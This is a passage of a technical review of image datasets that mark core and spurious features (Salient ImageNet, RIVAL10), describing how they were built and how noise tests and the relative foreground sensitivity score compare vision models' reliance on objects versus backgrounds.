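# Datasets that label core and spurious image features, and what they show about different vision models

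## Core and spurious features, and the kinds of model compared

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as otter, wok or volcano. Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, and an ordinary label does not indicate which part of the picture it refers to. Because many photographs of otters show water, a network can learn to associate water with otters, and it may then fail on otters out of water, as Wang, Moayeri and colleagues note in *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022).

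Classifiers are usually judged by their accuracy on photographs kept out of training, which cannot reveal that a network relies on water to recognize otters. The held-out photographs normally come from the same source as the training photographs and show otters in water about as often, so such a network still scores well. Moayeri (2025), in *Trust through Transparency*, calls the result "a false sense of security". To expose the reliance, a tester needs photographs of otters without water, and must first think to leave the water out. Since 2021, researchers have built datasets that record, for each class, which visual features belong to the object and which only accompany it, and have used them to compare how much different models depend on each kind of feature.

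### Core and spurious features

Most of this work follows the definitions in *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021). A core feature is always part of the object the class names, such as a bird's head for the class drake. A spurious feature, such as fingers for the class band aid, often appears with the object but is not part of it.

In their first studies, Singla and Feizi told paid online workers that a feature was spurious if it could be removed without changing the label. The workers marked limbs as spurious for the class dog, because a dog is still recognisable without them. The final definition depends only on whether the feature is part of the object, so core features, such as a dog's limbs, are not always needed to recognise the object. Spurious features can also be informative. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, give the example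 of a lit matchstick. The flame is spurious, but when its glare completely hides the stick, it is good evidence that a matchstick is there.

Singla and Feizi also give a formal definition with three variables: the label L, the core features C and the spurious features S. Once C is known, S and L are independent, or P(L | C, S) = P(L | C). For example, someone who can clearly see the whole animal learns nothing more about its species from the water. Singla and Feizi call this definition incomplete because real photographs involve other confounding factors. A practical difficulty is that the core features are not always visible, as in the matchstick example.

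Spurious features include both backgrounds, such as the greenery behind a grasshopper or the water behind an albatross, and accompanying objects, such as a baby in a bassinet, wires in front of a cougar or the branch a bird sits on. The line between the two is not sharp. For example, the instructions to workers list a flower behind a bee as background but a groom's flowers as another object. The distinction usually matters little, because both kinds count as spurious. It matters more when a test treats "background" as a synonym for "spurious", since accompanying objects are often in the foreground.

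Whether a feature is core also depends on the class, so no single list of spurious features works for all classes. Water is spurious for otter but not for lakeshore. Singla and colleagues found a learned feature that appears to detect mountains. It is core for the classes mountain, valley and volcano, and spurious for Alpine ibex, ski and marmot.

### What an object mask leaves out

A simpler kind of annotation is the object mask, which marks the pixels that the object occupies. The organisers of the main competition in image recognition used a related idea in 2011, when they added a task that required programs to draw a box around the object as well as name it. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the task was meant to test whether programs had learned the object's appearance and not its context.

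A mask or a box records where an object is, such as an otter, but treats everything outside it as a single background, whether that is water, rock, reeds or a keeper's hand. If a network fails when a tester corrupts the background, something in it mattered, but the mask doesn't show what. It also doesn't show which part of the otter the network uses. Singla and Feizi instead started with features that a trained network had already learned. They had people label each feature as core or spurious for a given class, and recorded where in each photograph the feature responds. This method can identify water specifically as a cue for otter.

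Singla and Feizi acknowledge that they may have missed some spurious features, and that their method may not work for signals that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender. The recorded regions can also miss parts of the object. Later tests therefore distinguish the spurious region, where a known spurious feature responds, from the non-core region, which is everything outside the known core features and may include parts of the object.

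### ImageNet and the networks that classify it

ImageNet is a collection of some 14 million photographs from the web, sorted by noun. Most of the comparisons use the 1,000 classes chosen for its annual competition. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the set used since 2012 has 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers collected the validation and test photographs with the same search-engine strategy as the training ones, so otters tend to appear with water in all three. Each photograph has one label, even if it shows several things. Some classes are very similar, such as the 120 breeds of dog.

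Two network designs dominate. A convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image, layer after layer. The standard example is ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and combines information across tokens using an operation called attention. The difference matters for testing because a transformer can run with some patches missing, whereas a convolutional network needs a complete rectangular image.

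Both designs typically end in the same way. The penultimate layer holds a list of numbers r₁, r₂, …, rₙ (2,048 of them in ResNet-50), each the activation of one neuron, and each of these is called a neural feature. A final linear layer turns them into a score for every class i:

zᵢ = wᵢ₁r₁ + wᵢ₂r₂ + … + wᵢₙrₙ + bᵢ

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Because the score is a sum, neural feature j contributes wᵢⱼrⱼ to the score for class i. If a neuron responds to water and adds a great deal to the otter score, the model is using a spurious feature.

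It is hard to tell what a neuron responds to, but adversarial training makes it easier. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can make an ordinary network give a wrong answer. In adversarial training, developers generate such altered images throughout training and teach the network to classify them correctly. Neurons in the resulting networks, also called robust networks, tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise, but the networks are less accurate on ordinary photographs. Researchers use adversarially trained networks to find the features that people label, and also include them among the models they test.

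### Labels, no labels and captions

How much the training method matters is still an open question. Wang and colleagues concluded that a model's reliance on spurious features depends far more on its training data than on its training method. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), which compares transformers on ImageNet, reports that the training method significantly affects a model's reliance on core and non-core features.

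Supervised training gives a network photographs labelled with their classes and adjusts its weights to make the correct class more likely. Self-supervised training uses photographs without labels. SimCLR trains the network to give similar outputs for two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of one photograph, and different outputs for different photographs. MoCo trains the network for the same goal, using a slowly updated second copy of it. DINO also uses a slowly updated copy, but trains the network to match the copy's output without contrasting different photographs. MAE (masked autoencoder) divides each photograph into patches, hides most of them, and trains a transformer to reconstruct their pixels.

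None of these methods produces a network that can label a photograph "otter". To test one, researchers usually freeze the network and fit a new linear layer on top, using labelled photographs. Moayeri did this with every model in one comparison, including the supervised ones, to preserve the features each had learned in its original training. Because the new layer learns from photographs in which otters swim, it can give weight to water even if nothing in the earlier training tied water to otters. A self-supervised model's test results therefore depend on both the frozen features and the added layer.

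CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, learns from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and trained two networks together, one to encode images as vectors and one to do the same for text. Given a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity between each image and its own text and lowers it for the N² − N wrong pairings. The trained model can classify images without any labelled examples (zero-shot classification). A user writes a phrase such as "a photo of an otter" for every class, and the model picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's. The best CLIP model matched the original ResNet-50's 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training photographs.

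Mathematically, the zero-shot classifier is again a linear layer, with weights that the text network generates from the class names. Researchers can also fit a linear layer to CLIP's image features using labelled images instead of text, so "CLIP" in a ranking may mean either classifier. Radford and colleagues give a reason to expect the zero-shot version to behave differently. A photograph contains many visual concepts, and examples alone don't specify which one the label means, whereas a class name does. This argument is incomplete for spurious features, because CLIP also learned what "otter" looks like from photographs, which probably had water in them too.

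Multimodal language models, which take an image and a question and reply in free text, are not trained on a fixed list of classes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) examines whether these models still associate objects with their usual surroundings.

### Three ways to test reliance

The most common test is to add random noise to one region of each photograph, such as a drake's head or the water around it, and count how many photographs the model still classifies correctly. The altered image is x + σ(z ⊙ m), where x is the original image, z is random noise drawn independently for each pixel value, m is a mask with values from 0 to 1, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The region stays visible under moderate noise.

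A harsher test removes the region entirely, by painting it black or grey or, with a transformer, by dropping its patches. The third approach compares unaltered photographs, such as those of otters in water and otters on land, or those that show the cue but not the object.

All three rest on the inference that if the answer changes when a region or cue changes, and nothing else relevant has changed, the model was using that region or cue. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the model was not using it. If the head or the water alone would be enough for the model to answer correctly, a tester can spoil either one without changing the answer, even though the model uses both.

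Some studies also use a measure that doesn't require comparing answers. They compute a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel influenced the model's output, and keep the strongest part. They then compare that region with the object mask using intersection-over-union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Two regions of 100 pixels that share 50 have an IoU of 50/150, or one third. A low IoU can mean that the model relies on the background, but a model that relies only on a drake's head will also score low against a mask of the entire bird.

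The main weakness of corrupting and removing regions is that the altered images are unlike anything in the training data, so the alteration itself may cause the error. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of a photograph of a flatworm, and a ResNet-50 then classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on the pattern of black squares. This happened whether or not the patches were important. Across ImageNet, once a quarter of the image was black, the network's answers were mostly unrelated to the original subject. A small vision transformer with the same patches dropped from its input mostly kept its answer or switched to a similar class, such as sea slug.

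Missing patches can also mislead transformers if the patches are left in place as black squares. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a transformer that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan but classifies the scan as healthy when irrelevant areas are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible. This result could be mistaken for evidence that the model relied on the irrelevant areas. Jain and colleagues found that retraining a ResNet on images with missing patches reduces the problem, but the test then measures what the retrained network relies on, rather than the original.

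Singla and Feizi chose noise over black paint for this reason, since noise preserves the image's content. Comparing a model's accuracy drop from noise on the core region with its drop from noise on the spurious region also helps, because a general sensitivity to noise affects both. These measures only partly solve the problem. Noise over a wide stretch of water disturbs more of the picture than noise over a small head. Wang and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the noise tests, also later objected that corrupting regions still gives models images unlike those they were trained on.

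Natural photographs avoid that objection, but they may differ in more than their backgrounds. Otters on land, for example, may also differ from otters in water in pose, size and lighting. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), a study of CLIP models, warns that lower accuracy on such photographs doesn't necessarily mean a model relies on the background. In most of the failures it examines, the models confuse closely related classes, and errors on flamingos may come from an unusual pose.

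## Salient ImageNet: labelling a network's features as core or spurious

Before Salient ImageNet, researchers usually looked for spurious features by guessing which cues might mislead a network, such as the pasture behind cows. They then paid people to mark those cues in large numbers of photographs, and sometimes had to collect new photographs, such as cows on beaches, to check the guess. Singla and Feizi objected that this costs too much for a dataset with 1,000 classes and misses any cue that nobody thinks of. They instead took candidate features from a trained network, so people only had to label them as core or spurious.

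### The network that supplies the features

The features come from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because people can rarely make sense of the neurons in an ordinary one. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph until an ordinary network's penultimate activations almost matched those for a completely different photograph, yet the altered photograph looked nearly unchanged to a person. When they altered images to maximize a single neuron's activation in an ordinary network, the results often looked meaningless.

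Adversarial training greatly reduces the problem. It looks for weights θ that keep the loss L, a measure of error, low on average even after the most damaging alteration within a set limit ε:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its label and δ is the change to its pixels. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. People ignore changes this small, and Engstrom and colleagues argue that a network trained to ignore them too will tend to use patterns closer to those people use. When they changed images to raise a single neuron's activation in such a network as high as possible, recognisable patterns appeared. A given neuron produced the same pattern from different starting images, and that pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most.

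Singla and Feizi used a ResNet-50, trained with ε = 3, only to supply features and masks for testing ordinary networks. It is not a good classifier, with an ImageNet accuracy of 57.9% according to *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022).

### Choosing five features per class

With 2,048 neurons and 1,000 classes, there are about two million pairs, too many for people to judge, so the method needs a shortlist. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier method, Barlow, which shortlisted the neurons that best predicted a network's mistakes. Barlow takes all the images of a class, or all those the network assigns to it, and marks each of the network's answers as right or wrong. It keeps the 20 neurons whose activations carry the most information about those marks, then fits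 a small decision tree that uses the activations to separate groups of images with many errors from groups with few. For the class purse, Barlow picked out a neuron that responds to buckles. A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 31% of all purse images, but 42% of those that barely activated the buckle neuron.

Barlow can only find features connected with mistakes. Suppose a network recognises every drake in the dataset by the water around it. There are no errors for the water neuron to predict, and Barlow overlooks it. Singla and Feizi therefore dropped the errors from the calculation and ranked neurons by how much they contribute to a class's score. Their measure, called neural feature importance, is

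IVᵢⱼ = r̄ⱼ(i) × wᵢⱼ

where r̄ⱼ(i) is the mean activation of neuron j over the training images that the adversarially trained network assigns to class i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight from that neuron to the class. IVᵢⱼ is thus the average amount that neuron j adds to the class score. For each class, Singla and Feizi kept the five neurons with the highest importance.

Because the ranking uses an average, cues that appear in most photographs of a class rank high, and a cue that is decisive in only a small share of the photographs can fall outside the top five.

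### Showing a neuron to people

Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, saw each neuron represented in three ways. One was the five images that activate it most, among those that the adversarially trained network assigns to the class. These images often have several things in common; in one example, all five show sky, water and ground.

A heatmap helps narrow down which part of an image activates a neuron. Just before the penultimate layer, the network has a coarse grid of activations for each neuron, with one value for each part of the image. The neural feature is the average of this grid. Singla and Feizi rescale the grid to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge it to the size of the image, which gives the neural activation map. They then overlay the map on the photograph in colour to make the heatmap, which highlights the ground in the example.

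Heatmaps are blurred, however, and can cover two things at once, such as a cougar and the wires in front of it. In these cases, the feature attack can help show which one the neuron responds to. It changes the photograph's pixels in small steps, each in the direction that raises the neuron's activation. After 25 steps, whatever the neuron responds to is exaggerated. In the cougar photograph, the wires became more prominent and the cougar did not. Neuhaus and colleagues argue that if the photograph already contains the cue, the attack may only enhance what is there. They start from a plain grey image, so any cue that appears must come from the network.

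Workers saw the neuron alongside the name and definition of the class, links to Wikipedia and three ordinary photographs of the object. They chose whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and gave a reason. Five workers judged each pair of class and neuron. The neuron counted as spurious for that class if at least three chose "separate object" or "background", and as core otherwise. At ten cents each, the 25,000 judgements needed for all 1,000 classes come to about $2,500, before fees and bonuses.

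Workers based their labels mostly on the heatmaps. In their written reasons for the first 232 classes, they used "highlighted", referring to the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", referring to the feature attacks, only 29 times. The instructions encouraged this by telling workers they could ignore the feature attack if the heatmap covered a single object. But workers also favoured the heatmaps in the Barlow study. When Singla, Nushi and colleagues asked them which view helped most, 43% of the answers named the heatmaps alone, 18% the feature attacks alone and 32% both.

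### From five photographs to a dataset

The workers labelled each pair of class and neuron from five photographs, which are too few to test a network. Singla and Feizi therefore extended each label to the 65 photographs that activate the neuron most, out of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class. Each photograph's neural activation map serves as a core mask or a spurious mask, depending on the workers' label. This assumes that a neuron that responds to water in the top five photographs still responds to water in the 65th.

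To check the assumption, Singla and Feizi showed workers new panels with the five strongest and the five weakest of the 65 photographs side by side, and asked whether the heatmaps focused on the same thing. A majority said yes for 152 of the 160 spurious features. Singla and Feizi did not run this check on core features.

The first version of the dataset covers 232 classes. Singla and Feizi chose them by merging lists of the 50 classes on which a standard or an adversarially trained ResNet-50 does best and the 50 on which it does worst. Singla and colleagues later labelled the other 768 classes in the same way to create Salient ImageNet-1M. They also ran a wider check on the 260 photographs that most strongly activate each core or spurious feature. Workers saw 15 of these, including the five with the weakest activation.

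| | First version | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Pairs of class and neuron | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Core pairs | 1,000 | 4,370 |
| Spurious pairs | 160 | 630 |
| Classes with at least one spurious feature | 93 | 357 |
| Photographs per feature in the range of the check | 65 | 260 |
| Core features that passed | no check | 4,216 (96.48%) |
| Spurious features that passed | 152 (95%) | 547 (86.83%) |

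The totals for all classes are those Singla and colleagues report, although the counts from their two rounds of labelling add up to 4,372 core and 628 spurious pairs. The unusual choice of the first 232 classes seems to have made little difference, since workers judged 13.8% of the pairs spurious in the first round and 12.2% in the second. The first version contains 52,521 photographs, fewer than 65 per pair, because one photograph can be among those that most strongly activate several neurons.

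In the wider check, about one in eight spurious features failed, compared with one in 28 core features. Spurious masks are therefore less reliable than core masks, which matters for any test that adds noise to the regions they cover. Passing the check shows only that the maps highlight the same thing in strong and weak photographs, not that the workers were right to call it core or spurious, or that the mask covers all of it.

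The University of Maryland's public release, the *Salient Imagenet Dataset*, includes many masks outside the checked range. It contains 6,405,835 masks, five for each of ImageNet's 1,281,167 training photographs. The 260 strongest photographs for each of 5,000 features account for 1.3 million masks, about a fifth of the total. Singla and colleagues warn that the remaining masks may be of lower quality, and note that users can use only the strongest photographs for each feature.

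### Drakes, water and the first noise test

Singla and Feizi used the masks to measure how much a standard ResNet-50 depends on each feature. They added noise with the formula x + σ(z ⊙ m), using one feature's mask m at a time and σ = 0.25, which leaves the pictures easy to recognise.

The class drake gave the clearest result. The network classifies about 95% of drake training photographs correctly. Workers had marked two of the five features as spurious, both in the bird's surroundings, such as the water, and three as core, including the bird's head. Adding noise to the spurious regions lowered accuracy by 41.5 and 46.2 points, while adding it to the core regions lowered accuracy by 0, 1.5 and 4.6 points.

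Part of the gap arises because the masks for the surroundings have higher values over a larger area than the masks for parts of the bird, and so let in more noise. Singla and Feizi repeated the comparison with stronger noise on the core regions, so that the total noise in the core and spurious regions was about equal. The drops from noise on the drake's core regions then rose to between 8 and 17 points, still far below the drops from noise on the spurious regions.

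They published such comparisons for 15 classes and wrote that the trends were similar after matching. However, the result changes for several classes. The table shows some of the 15 classes, with drops in percentage points.

| Class | Core drop, σ = 0.25 | Core drop, noise matched | Spurious drop, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wok | 1.5 | 3.1 | 46.2 |
| Drake (one core and one spurious feature) | 4.6 | 16.9 | 46.2 |
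| Lycaenid (a butterfly) | 3.1 | 16.9 | 43.1 |
| Bulbul | 4.6 | 29.2 | 27.7 |
| Jacamar | 0.0 | 38.5 | 21.5 |
| Coucal | 0.0 | 41.5 | 27.7 |
| House finch | 3.1 | 60.0 | 24.6 |

The spurious feature still matters more after matching in 11 of the 15 classes. The core feature matters more for the jacamar, the coucal and the house finch, and the two drops for the bulbul differ by one photograph out of 65.

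In the test's most quoted result, Singla and Feizi found that in 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. The count uses unmatched noise, so the real number is probably lower. The criterion is also generous, because it compares a class's most influential spurious feature with its least influential core feature. A class can qualify even if another core feature matters more than either.

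A spurious label alone does not show how much a network depends on the feature. Workers marked neuron 925 as spurious for five animals that live in or on water. Adding noise to the region where it responds lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 41.5 points for the drake and 27.7 for the hippopotamus, but by only 4.6 for the black swan and 3.1 for both the American coot and the red-breasted merganser. Yet for both the hippopotamus and the merganser, this neuron had the highest importance of any neuron. One likely reason for the mismatch is that importance is calculated for one class at a time. A neuron that raises the scores of all water birds equally can rank high for each of them but do little to distinguish between them. Importance was also calculated for the adversarially trained network, whereas the noise test used a different one.

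### Four models that lose about as much either way

To compare whole models, Singla and Feizi needed a single number for each kind of region. They merged all the spurious masks of a photograph into one mask s, by taking the highest value at each pixel, and all its core masks into a mask c in the same way. For a class i and a model h:

- Core accuracy is the share of photographs for which h(x + σ(z ⊙ s)) = i. The noise is on the spurious region, so the core region is left to decide.
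- Spurious accuracy is the share for which h(x + σ(z ⊙ c)) = i, with the noise on the core region.

Both are then averages over classes. A model that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

Singla and Feizi tested a ResNet-50, a wider version called Wide ResNet-50-2, and two sizes of EfficientNet, another convolutional design. At every noise level, adding noise to the spurious regions reduced each model's accuracy about as much as adding it to the core regions. Singla and Feizi concluded that these models do not distinguish the two kinds of region, and added that ordinary training does not require them to.

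The evidence for this conclusion is weak because the two accuracies come from different photographs. Core accuracy requires photographs with a spurious mask, which only 93 classes have, while spurious accuracy requires photographs with a core mask, which 229 of the 232 classes have. The drops could be equal across these two sets of classes even if they differ within each class. Singla and colleagues raised this objection themselves and noted that core and spurious masks can overlap. A mask centred on the background often covers part of the object, so "spurious" noise also damages the core region and makes a model seem to depend on the background more than it does. They therefore revised both measures before using them to rank 42 models.

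The same experiment gives better support for a narrower finding, that two classes can have the same ordinary accuracy but depend on clean surroundings to very different degrees. Without noise, accuracy was 100% for both triumphal arch and ostrich. Under very strong noise on the spurious regions (σ = 2), it fell to about 40% for the arch and almost to zero for the ostrich. All the photographs in the dataset come from ImageNet's training set, so the models had already learned from them, and accuracy without noise is higher than it would be on new photographs.

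### What the labels miss

All 5,000 labels describe patterns that a single ResNet-50 learned. If an EfficientNet relies on a cue for which that ResNet-50 has no prominent neuron, the dataset has no mask for the cue, so noise tests that use these masks will not reveal the reliance.

Using only five neurons per class also misses some cues, including ones that the ResNet-50 itself uses. In the first version, workers found spurious features at every rank from one to five, and more at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three, so they would probably have found more at rank six. Neuhaus and colleagues report that a feeder is visible in about 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds, and that classifiers can answer "hummingbird" when shown a feeder without any bird. None of the five neurons for hummingbird picks out the feeder, because all five respond to similar photographs. Neuhaus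 and colleagues found it by looking for combinations of neurons that vary most among the images of a class, which brings out cues present in only some of them. They found graffiti for the class freight car and plants for koala in the same way, and showed that the ResNet-50 behind Salient ImageNet depends on these cues too. Singla and Feizi's instructions to workers had included graffiti on a freight car as an example of a separate object.

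The style of a photograph, such as professional lighting, may be another cue that a heatmap cannot show because, like a person's gender, it has no specific location in the image. When Singla, Nushi and colleagues asked 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft to try Barlow, one concluded that the network recognised water jugs only in professional photographs or against a clean background. Of these two cues, a heatmap can show only the background.

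Another difficulty is that one neuron serves many classes. Singla and colleagues take the mountain neuron's double label, core for volcano and spurious for marmot, as a sign that networks recognise patterns well but have difficulty distinguishing the ones essential to a class. Networks can also rely heavily on surroundings. For marmot, workers marked a neuron that responds to rocks as spurious, and adding noise to the rocks lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 95.4% to 30.8%.

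Labelling a neuron core for one class and spurious for another is more worrying if the neuron responds to different things in the two classes. Neuhaus and colleagues observe that this happens for some neurons, with quite different-looking images in each class, and attribute it to the network having only 2,048 neurons for 1,000 classes. Some of the Microsoft practitioners also had trouble describing a neuron because it seemed to combine two concepts, such as sky and wires. In such cases, a single label of core or spurious is partly wrong however the workers vote.

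*Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) is the one independent check of the labels themselves. It covers 90 classes, 15 for each number of spurious features from zero to five. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures that raise both a class's score and the activation of one of its five neurons. Software then searched the pictures for the class's object. They counted the neuron as core if the object filled enough of the pictures, and as spurious otherwise. For marmot, the generated pictures matched the workers' labels, showing marmots for the core neurons and rocks for the spurious ones.

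The two methods agreed in more than 80% of cases for living things whose five features were all core or all spurious. In classes with a mixture, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level. Pennisi and colleagues attribute the low figure to the quality of the crowd labels, and argue that heatmaps and feature attacks make it hard to see what a neuron responds to. In support, they had 100 computer science students rate how closely feature attacks and the generated pictures resembled the highlighted part of a photograph. Feature attacks averaged 2.40 out of 5, and the generated pictures averaged 3.08.

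Their own method could also explain the result. Each picture has to raise the class score as well as the neuron's activation, so the pictures for the five neurons of one class may look alike, and the software would then give all five the same label. That would produce high agreement in uniform classes and poor agreement in mixed ones even if the workers had made no mistakes. Pennisi and colleagues also acknowledge that the generator sometimes gets stuck and makes unclear images. The result is a reason to be cautious about individual labels in mixed classes, but it does not show which of the two methods is wrong.

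### The matchstick's flame

The flame of a lit matchstick is spurious by definition, yet it can be the best evidence in the picture, and more careful labelling would not resolve this problem. In one photograph that Singla and colleagues discuss, most of the stick is outside the frame, and the adversarially trained network gives the right answer because of the flame, which a person would rely on too.

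The flame is still weaker evidence than the stick. Neuron 1986, which workers marked as spurious for matchstick, is also a spurious feature of the class lighter. A flame can suggest that the picture shows something used to light a fire, but it does not show whether that object is a matchstick or a lighter.

This case shows that a drop in accuracy under noise is not always a fault in the model. Adding noise to the region that activates this neuron lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on matchsticks from 96.9% to 53.8% and a CLIP transformer's from 55.4% to 10.8%, while a supervised vision transformer lost less than five percentage points. The supervised transformer clearly depends less on the flame. But the ResNet-50 may have lost some of its correct answers on photographs in which the flame was the best evidence available.

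Singla and colleagues tried to measure how often spurious features help or harm the network, without using noise. For 324 classes with both core and spurious features, they compared the images that the adversarially trained network correctly assigned to the class with those it wrongly assigned to it. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had stronger spurious features and weaker core features, which suggests that the spurious features caused the errors. For example, the network misclassified a fireboat as an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. In 17 classes, the wrongly assigned images had misleadingly strong core features, while the correctly assigned ones had stronger spurious features, which helped the network. In the remaining 223 classes, the comparison did not separate the two effects. Harm was about five times as common as help in the classes where it did, but Singla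 and colleagues still advise against removing spurious features from every class without first examining their effects.

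## RIVAL10: noise on the object against noise on the background

The noise tests on Salient ImageNet depend on masks produced by a network, which are blurred, sometimes overlap and often miss part of the object. For *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) paid people to outline objects by hand. Their dataset, RIVAL10 (Rich Visual Attributes with Localization), covers far fewer classes but cleanly separates the object from the background in every photograph. They used it to compare 17 models, using a score they devised called relative foreground sensitivity (RFS).

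### Ten classes with hand-drawn masks

RIVAL10 contains 26,484 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, merged in pairs into ten: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck. For example, the bird class combines goldfinches and house finches, and the ship class combines ocean liners and container ships. About 21,200 of the photographs are for training and 5,300 for testing.

Each photograph has a mask for the whole object and yes-or-no labels for 18 attributes, such as beak, floppy ears, horns, wheels and metallic. Every attribute that is present also has a mask. Seven attributes (metallic, hairy, wet, tall, long, rectangular and patterned) describe the whole object and reuse its mask, so only 11 have masks for specific parts. A linear classifier given only the 18 labels, without the image, predicts the class with 93.3% accuracy.

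The annotators came from Mechanical Turk, where 218 workers took an entrance exam of 20 photographs. To pass, they needed at least 0.75 for both precision (the share of the attributes they ticked that were correct) and recall (the share of the attributes present that they ticked). Ninety passed, and 39 went on to the main task. A second exam required five outlines with an average IoU of at least 0.7 against reference masks. During the main task, about one photograph in 20 had a known answer. On these, workers averaged 0.81 precision, 0.84 recall and a mask IoU of 0.745. Two masks of equal size with that IoU share about 85% of their area, so the outlines are good but not exact.

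The object mask m contains only zeros and ones, and the background is 1 − m. The two regions therefore never overlap, and every photograph has both, whereas Singla and Feizi had to measure core and spurious accuracy on different photographs. The masks also don't depend on what any network has learned. But they are expensive, since each attribute mask in each photograph cost ten cents. In Salient ImageNet, five judgements at ten cents each labelled a neuron that then supplied masks for many photographs. Like any object mask, the RIVAL10 masks also can't show whether a model used the water around a ship or the sky above it.

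Moayeri and colleagues also used the attribute masks to check how well neurons locate attributes. For each attribute of a class, they searched an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for the neuron whose saliency maps best matched the hand-drawn masks in the ten training photographs that activated it most. They then tested that neuron on new photographs. For the floppy ears of dogs, the average IoU between the saliency maps and the hand-drawn masks was about 0.5, which suggests that neuron-derived masks can be in the right place without being precise. When they repeated the search across all classes, the chosen neurons' activations did not separate photographs with the attribute from those without it. This supports Salient ImageNet's decision to label each neuron separately for each class.

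### From a raw gap to relative foreground sensitivity

The test makes two noisy versions of each photograph with the noise formula used on Salient ImageNet. The mask is m for object noise and 1 − m for background noise. Pixel values outside 0 to 1 are clipped to the nearest limit. Let a_obj be a model's accuracy under object noise and a_bg its accuracy under background noise. A model that relies mainly on the object should lose more accuracy when the noise is on the object, so a_bg − a_obj should be large.

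This raw gap is misleading when models differ in how well they tolerate noise. Suppose one model scores 95% under background noise and 85% under object noise, and another scores 55% and 45%. Both gaps are 10 points. But the first model averages 90%, which limits the gap to 20 points because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The second averages 50%, which allows a gap of up to 100 points. The possible gap is also small for a model that gets almost every image wrong, since accuracy cannot fall below zero.

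The largest possible gap follows from these two limits. Call the average accuracy a and the gap d. Then

a_bg = a + d/2 and a_obj = a − d/2

Since a_bg cannot exceed 1, d can be at most 2(1 − a). Since a_obj cannot be negative, d can be at most 2a. Both conditions must hold, so the largest possible gap is the smaller of the two, 2 min(a, 1 − a). RFS is the actual gap divided by this maximum:

RFS = (a_bg − a_obj) / (2 min(a, 1 − a))

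RFS ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means background noise lowers accuracy more than object noise does. In the example, the first model has an RFS of 10/20 = 0.5, and the second has an RFS of 10/100 = 0.1.

The correction matters less when one model loses more accuracy than another under object noise but less under background noise. *Saliency-R1* (2026) trains a model that answers questions about images and compares it with the original model using the same kind of noise. The new model shows this pattern, so the raw drops are enough to suggest that it relies more on the object.

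RFS can depend on a small number of photographs when a model's accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If a model scores 99% under background noise and 98% under object noise, the largest possible gap at that average accuracy is three points, so RFS is 0.33. The one-point difference amounts to about 53 of 5,300 photographs.

For a single photograph, Moayeri and colleagues replace the two accuracies with the model's probabilities for the correct class. Suppose a model gives "ship" a probability of 0.2 under background noise and 0.6 under object noise. The average is 0.4, so the largest possible gap is 0.8. The actual gap is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the score is −0.4/0.8 = −0.5. The score is negative because noise on the background reduced the probability more than noise on the ship did.

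### The 17 models

Moayeri and colleagues put all the models on the same task by freezing each network and training a new linear layer to sort its features into the ten classes. The transformers include two families trained with class labels, ViT and DeiT. ViT, the original vision transformer, was first trained here on ImageNet-21k, a much larger set of labelled photographs than the usual 1,000-class ImageNet. DeiT (data-efficient image transformer) uses only the smaller set and compensates by altering the training photographs in many ways (heavy augmentation).

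| Group | Models | Training data | Accuracy on the ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet | 4 | ImageNet | 95.5–99.4% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet | 2 | ImageNet | 91.8–93.8% |
| SimCLR ResNet | 1 | ImageNet, without labels | 93.9% |
| CLIP ResNet | 2 | Images with text | 96.3% |
| CLIP transformer | 2 | Images with text | 98.4–99.2% |
| ViT | 3 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 94.8–99.6% |
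| DeiT | 3 | ImageNet | 96.4–99.7% |

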